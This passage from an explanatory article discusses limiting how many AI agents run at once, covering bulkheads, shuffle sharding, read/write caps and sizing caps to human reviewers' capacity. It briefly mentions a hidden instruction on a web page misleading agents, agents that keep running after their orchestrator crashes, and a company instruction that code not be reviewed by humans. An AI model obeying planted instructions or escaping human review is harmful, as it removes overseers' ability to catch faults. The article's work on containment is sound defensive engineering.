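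Settings can also remove a cap at one level and leave it at another. In Claude Code's ultracode mode, the model decides when to start workflows. Anthropic says the software doesn't enforce the session's separate limit on agents the model starts directly while this mode is on. One request may also lead to several workflows, for example to study, change and check the code. These run one after another, so they increase the total number of agents but not the number running at once. For a whole organization, Inventive HQ mentions a central setting that turns workflows off entirely, whereas a shared cap would only limit them.

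A cap is most useful at the level of whatever might fail.

| The cap applies to | Fault it suits | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Each workflow | A wrong instruction in that workflow | A broken credential that ten workflows use |
| Each tool | A search service that makes agents hang | A wrong instruction that agents follow with other tools |
| Each credential | A key that expires or leaks | A wrong instruction to agents with different keys |
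| Each customer | A customer's document that crashes agents | A mistake in the prompt for all customers |
| The whole company | A fault in something every workflow uses | One large job that takes every slot |

The last gap is common in ordinary job queues. Perham (2019), in *Workload Isolation with Queue Sharding*, describes a customer who submits 100,000 low-priority jobs at once. The jobs might take an hour or two, and everyone else's low-priority work waits behind them. A separate queue for urgent jobs protects those jobs, but not other customers' low-priority jobs. A cap per customer would protect those too.

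A company can combine limits at several levels by requiring each task to have a slot at every level. Suppose it allows 40 agents in total, 16 per workflow and five per database credential. Three full workflows would need 48 agents but get 40, of which at most five could use the same credential. The orchestrator should admit a task only when all its slots are free. Otherwise, a workflow with 16 tasks that share a credential could have five running and 11 holding slots while they wait for it.

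A limit outside the workflow also helps when the orchestrator fails. Suppose an orchestrator crashes while its 16 agents keep running. Its replacement starts counting from zero and launches 16 more, so 32 agents are running under a cap of 16. Reid and colleagues recommend a ceiling on the whole platform because it still applies to agents that keep running after the program that started them has stopped. They also suggest giving every agent a maximum lifespan.

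The smallest shared system may need the tightest cap. In *Stability Patterns ... and Antipatterns*, Nygard (2012) describes an online store with 3,000 threads, an order system with 450 and a scheduling system with 25. The store can easily overwhelm the scheduling system. The company ran equal numbers of each during development and testing, so the imbalance would appear only in production. Teams building agent workflows can make the same mistake if they test with two agents and then release with 50.

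### Bulkheads

Programmers call separate pools of resources "bulkheads", after the watertight partitions inside a ship. O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an excerpt from Michael Nygard's *Release It!*, explains that these partitions keep a single hole from sinking the ship by confining the water to one compartment.

In a shared pool, hung agents can gradually take every slot. If a team instead reserves 12 of its 16 slots for editing files and four for web research, a broken search tool can block only those four, and editing continues.

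The drawback of this design is idle capacity. When there is no research to do, four slots stay empty, and 200 edits take 167 minutes instead of 125. Nygard advises teams to decide in advance whether they can accept this loss. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* advises against the design when the loss is unacceptable or when the design adds more complexity than the job needs.

A team can avoid some of the waste by limiting research to four slots without reserving them. Editing could then use all 16 slots when no research is running. But a long queue of edits might fill every slot and keep research waiting, so the team has to choose which kind of work most needs protection.

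At a larger scale, a company can run several complete copies of a system, called cells, that each serve some of its customers. In an example from AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures*, ten cells share 100 requests, and a failure in one cell leaves 90 percent of requests unaffected. AWS recommends setting a maximum size for each cell and adding cells as demand grows.

This protection depends on keeping the cells separate. AWS lists shared state and simultaneous updates to all cells among the common mistakes. If 200 files were split into ten groups of 20, a crash or a corrupted notes file would affect only one group, but a wrong instruction sent to all ten groups at once would affect all 200 files. Following AWS's advice to stagger updates would mean starting one group of 20 files before the others.

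### Shuffle sharding

With ordinary bulkheads, a failure in one compartment affects every customer in it. Shuffle sharding reduces this problem by giving each customer a different, partly overlapping combination of compartments.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains shuffle-sharding with an example of eight workers, which can be servers, queues or other resources. If AWS divides them into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both workers in a pair takes down service for a quarter of all customers. But eight workers can form 28 pairs, and if AWS spreads customers over all of them, only about one customer in 28 has the same pair and loses both workers.

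An agent company could do the same with its slots. Suppose it has 28 clients and divides its 16 slots into eight groups of two. Each client gets a different pair of groups, so it can use four slots. One client then sends a document that hangs every agent that processes it.

| Arrangement | Other clients with no working slots | Other clients with half their slots | Other clients unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
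| One shared pool | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Four fixed pairs of groups | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| All 28 possible pairs | 0 | 12 | 15 |

The twelve clients in the middle column keep working only if the orchestrator sends their tasks to the healthy group. *Shuffle Sharding*, an older AWS article, relies on retries for this. In a shared pool, the same retries could let the faulty document crash one worker after another, but under shuffle sharding it can reach only its own client's pair. The article adds that limiting how fast customers send requests doesn't prevent this kind of crash.

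The older article gives 56 possible pairs instead of 28 because it counts each pair twice. It also gives 1,680 combinations of four workers instead of 70 because it counts each combination repeatedly.

Much of the capacity can sit idle. If only one client has work, its agents can use four slots while the other 12 stay empty, so its 200 files would take 500 minutes instead of 125. *Shuffle Sharding*, from the documentation for the monitoring data store Cortex, describes the same trade-off. Cortex by default spreads load evenly over all machines, but one misbehaving customer can then affect everyone.

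The method works much better with more workers. AWS uses it in Route 53, its service for translating domain names into network addresses. Each domain gets four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers. When an attacker floods one domain with traffic, AWS can move that domain to dedicated capacity without other customers noticing.

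### Separate caps for reading and writing

A team can also allow many agents to read at once but only a few to write. OpenAI's advice to start with parallel reading is consistent with this, and so is the cost model. If a failed search costs $5 to repeat and a wrong edit costs $200 to repair, the model gives no containment cap for searches and a cap of 9 for edits.

Suppose each ten-minute task consists of eight minutes of reading and two minutes of writing. With 20 slots for reading and five for writing, each stage handles 2.5 files a minute, and the job takes about an hour and a half. With a single cap of 16, it takes just over two hours.

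The lower cap on writing protects less than it seems to, however, because writing takes only two minutes. Five slots can change about 42 files during a fifteen-minute delay (5 × (1 + 15/2)), while a cap of 5 on whole tasks would expose about 12 files. In this example, separate caps save time without increasing the damage much compared with a single cap of 16, but they are less safe than a cap of 5 on whole tasks.

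Reading can also do harm, as the wrong renewal date and the hidden instruction on a web page showed. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a writing slot after reading may also base its edit on code that another agent has since changed.

It can be hard to classify an action as reading or writing. A command that runs tests may also reset a database, while an edit to a disposable copy of the code changes nothing important until somebody merges it. The version of Claude Code described in *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* automatically approves workflow agents' file edits but may require approval before they fetch a web page. Where agents work in separate copies, a low limit makes more sense for merges, payments and messages than for edits.

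### How many agents can people review?

If agents finish files faster than people can check them, a queue builds up and faults take longer to find. The detection delay then grows with the cap, whereas the cost model uses a constant fifteen minutes.

Suppose one reviewer reads every changed file and needs two minutes for each. With a cap of 5, the agents finish one file every two minutes, and the reviewer can just keep up. With a cap of 16, they finish more than three in that time. After an hour, 66 files are waiting, and a newly finished file will wait more than two hours for review.

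If the instruction goes wrong at that point, the reviewer won't see the first bad file until the agents have finished the whole job, and all 104 remaining files will have the fault. With a cap of 5, the reviewer would see a bad file after about twelve minutes, when about 11 files have the fault.

The higher cap doesn't deliver reviewed work any sooner, because reading 200 files takes the reviewer 400 minutes either way. To match agents to reviewers, a team can use:

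cap = number of reviewers × task time ÷ review time

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, reaches similar numbers from experience. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), he argues that the right number of agents is the number a person can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), he puts his own ceiling at three or four and describes a two-hour session with three agents, each producing work he can review in half an hour. The formula allows four, so running three leaves half an hour spare. These essays are one practitioner's opinion, not measurements.

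Osmani also suggests giving each agent a narrower task before reducing the number of agents, and having agents prove routine points with tests or screenshots. If that cuts review time from two minutes to one, the cap can double from 5 to 10. His suggestion to review several agents' work in one sitting saves the effort of switching between tasks but delays detection. At a cap of 5, a reviewer who waits for batches of 20 files might not see a bad file for 50 minutes, by which time the fault could have reached 30 files.

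Several studies from 2026 suggest that AI tools put pressure on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double its merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the main code. The company reached its target after ten months, but each reviewer then handled about twice as many requests. Automated reviews came to cover more requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

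The same study found no rise in the rate at which developers reversed or fixed merged changes. Perhaps the lighter review was good enough, or perhaps some problems take longer to appear. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 60.7 percent considered low-effort, AI-generated requests from newcomers a problem, including 25.9 percent who called them a major one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, warns that the changing workload can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Both studies examine workload but not how long a shared fault stays hidden, so the effect on detection delay is still a calculation rather than a measured result.

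Some companies want to take people out of code review. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But automated review doesn't necessarily save people work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined GitHub projects that adopted an AI reviewer. Afterwards, their maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and 14 percent more comments on each. Bots also submitted more and larger pull requests.

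Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. They also recommend slipping known errors into the queue to check that reviewers still catch them, since a tired reviewer can keep the queue short by approving everything.

When reviewers can't keep up, the order in which they read files also matters. Even at a cap of 16, reviewers who checked the newest file first would find the bad instruction after about twelve minutes, when it had reached about 35 files instead of 104. They would still need to review the older files before anyone merged them.

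A stricter approach is for each task to keep its slot until someone has reviewed its result. With 16 slots, at most 16 files can then be in progress or awaiting review, so a fault can reach no more than 16 files before the reviewer sees the first bad one, however slowly they work. This holds only if the reviewer recognizes the mistake.

If every file needs review anyway, this rule adds almost no time. The reviewer still finishes a file every two minutes, with about five agents running and 11 files waiting. Six slots would be enough if every task took exactly ten minutes, but a few more would keep the reviewer from running out of files when some agents take longer.
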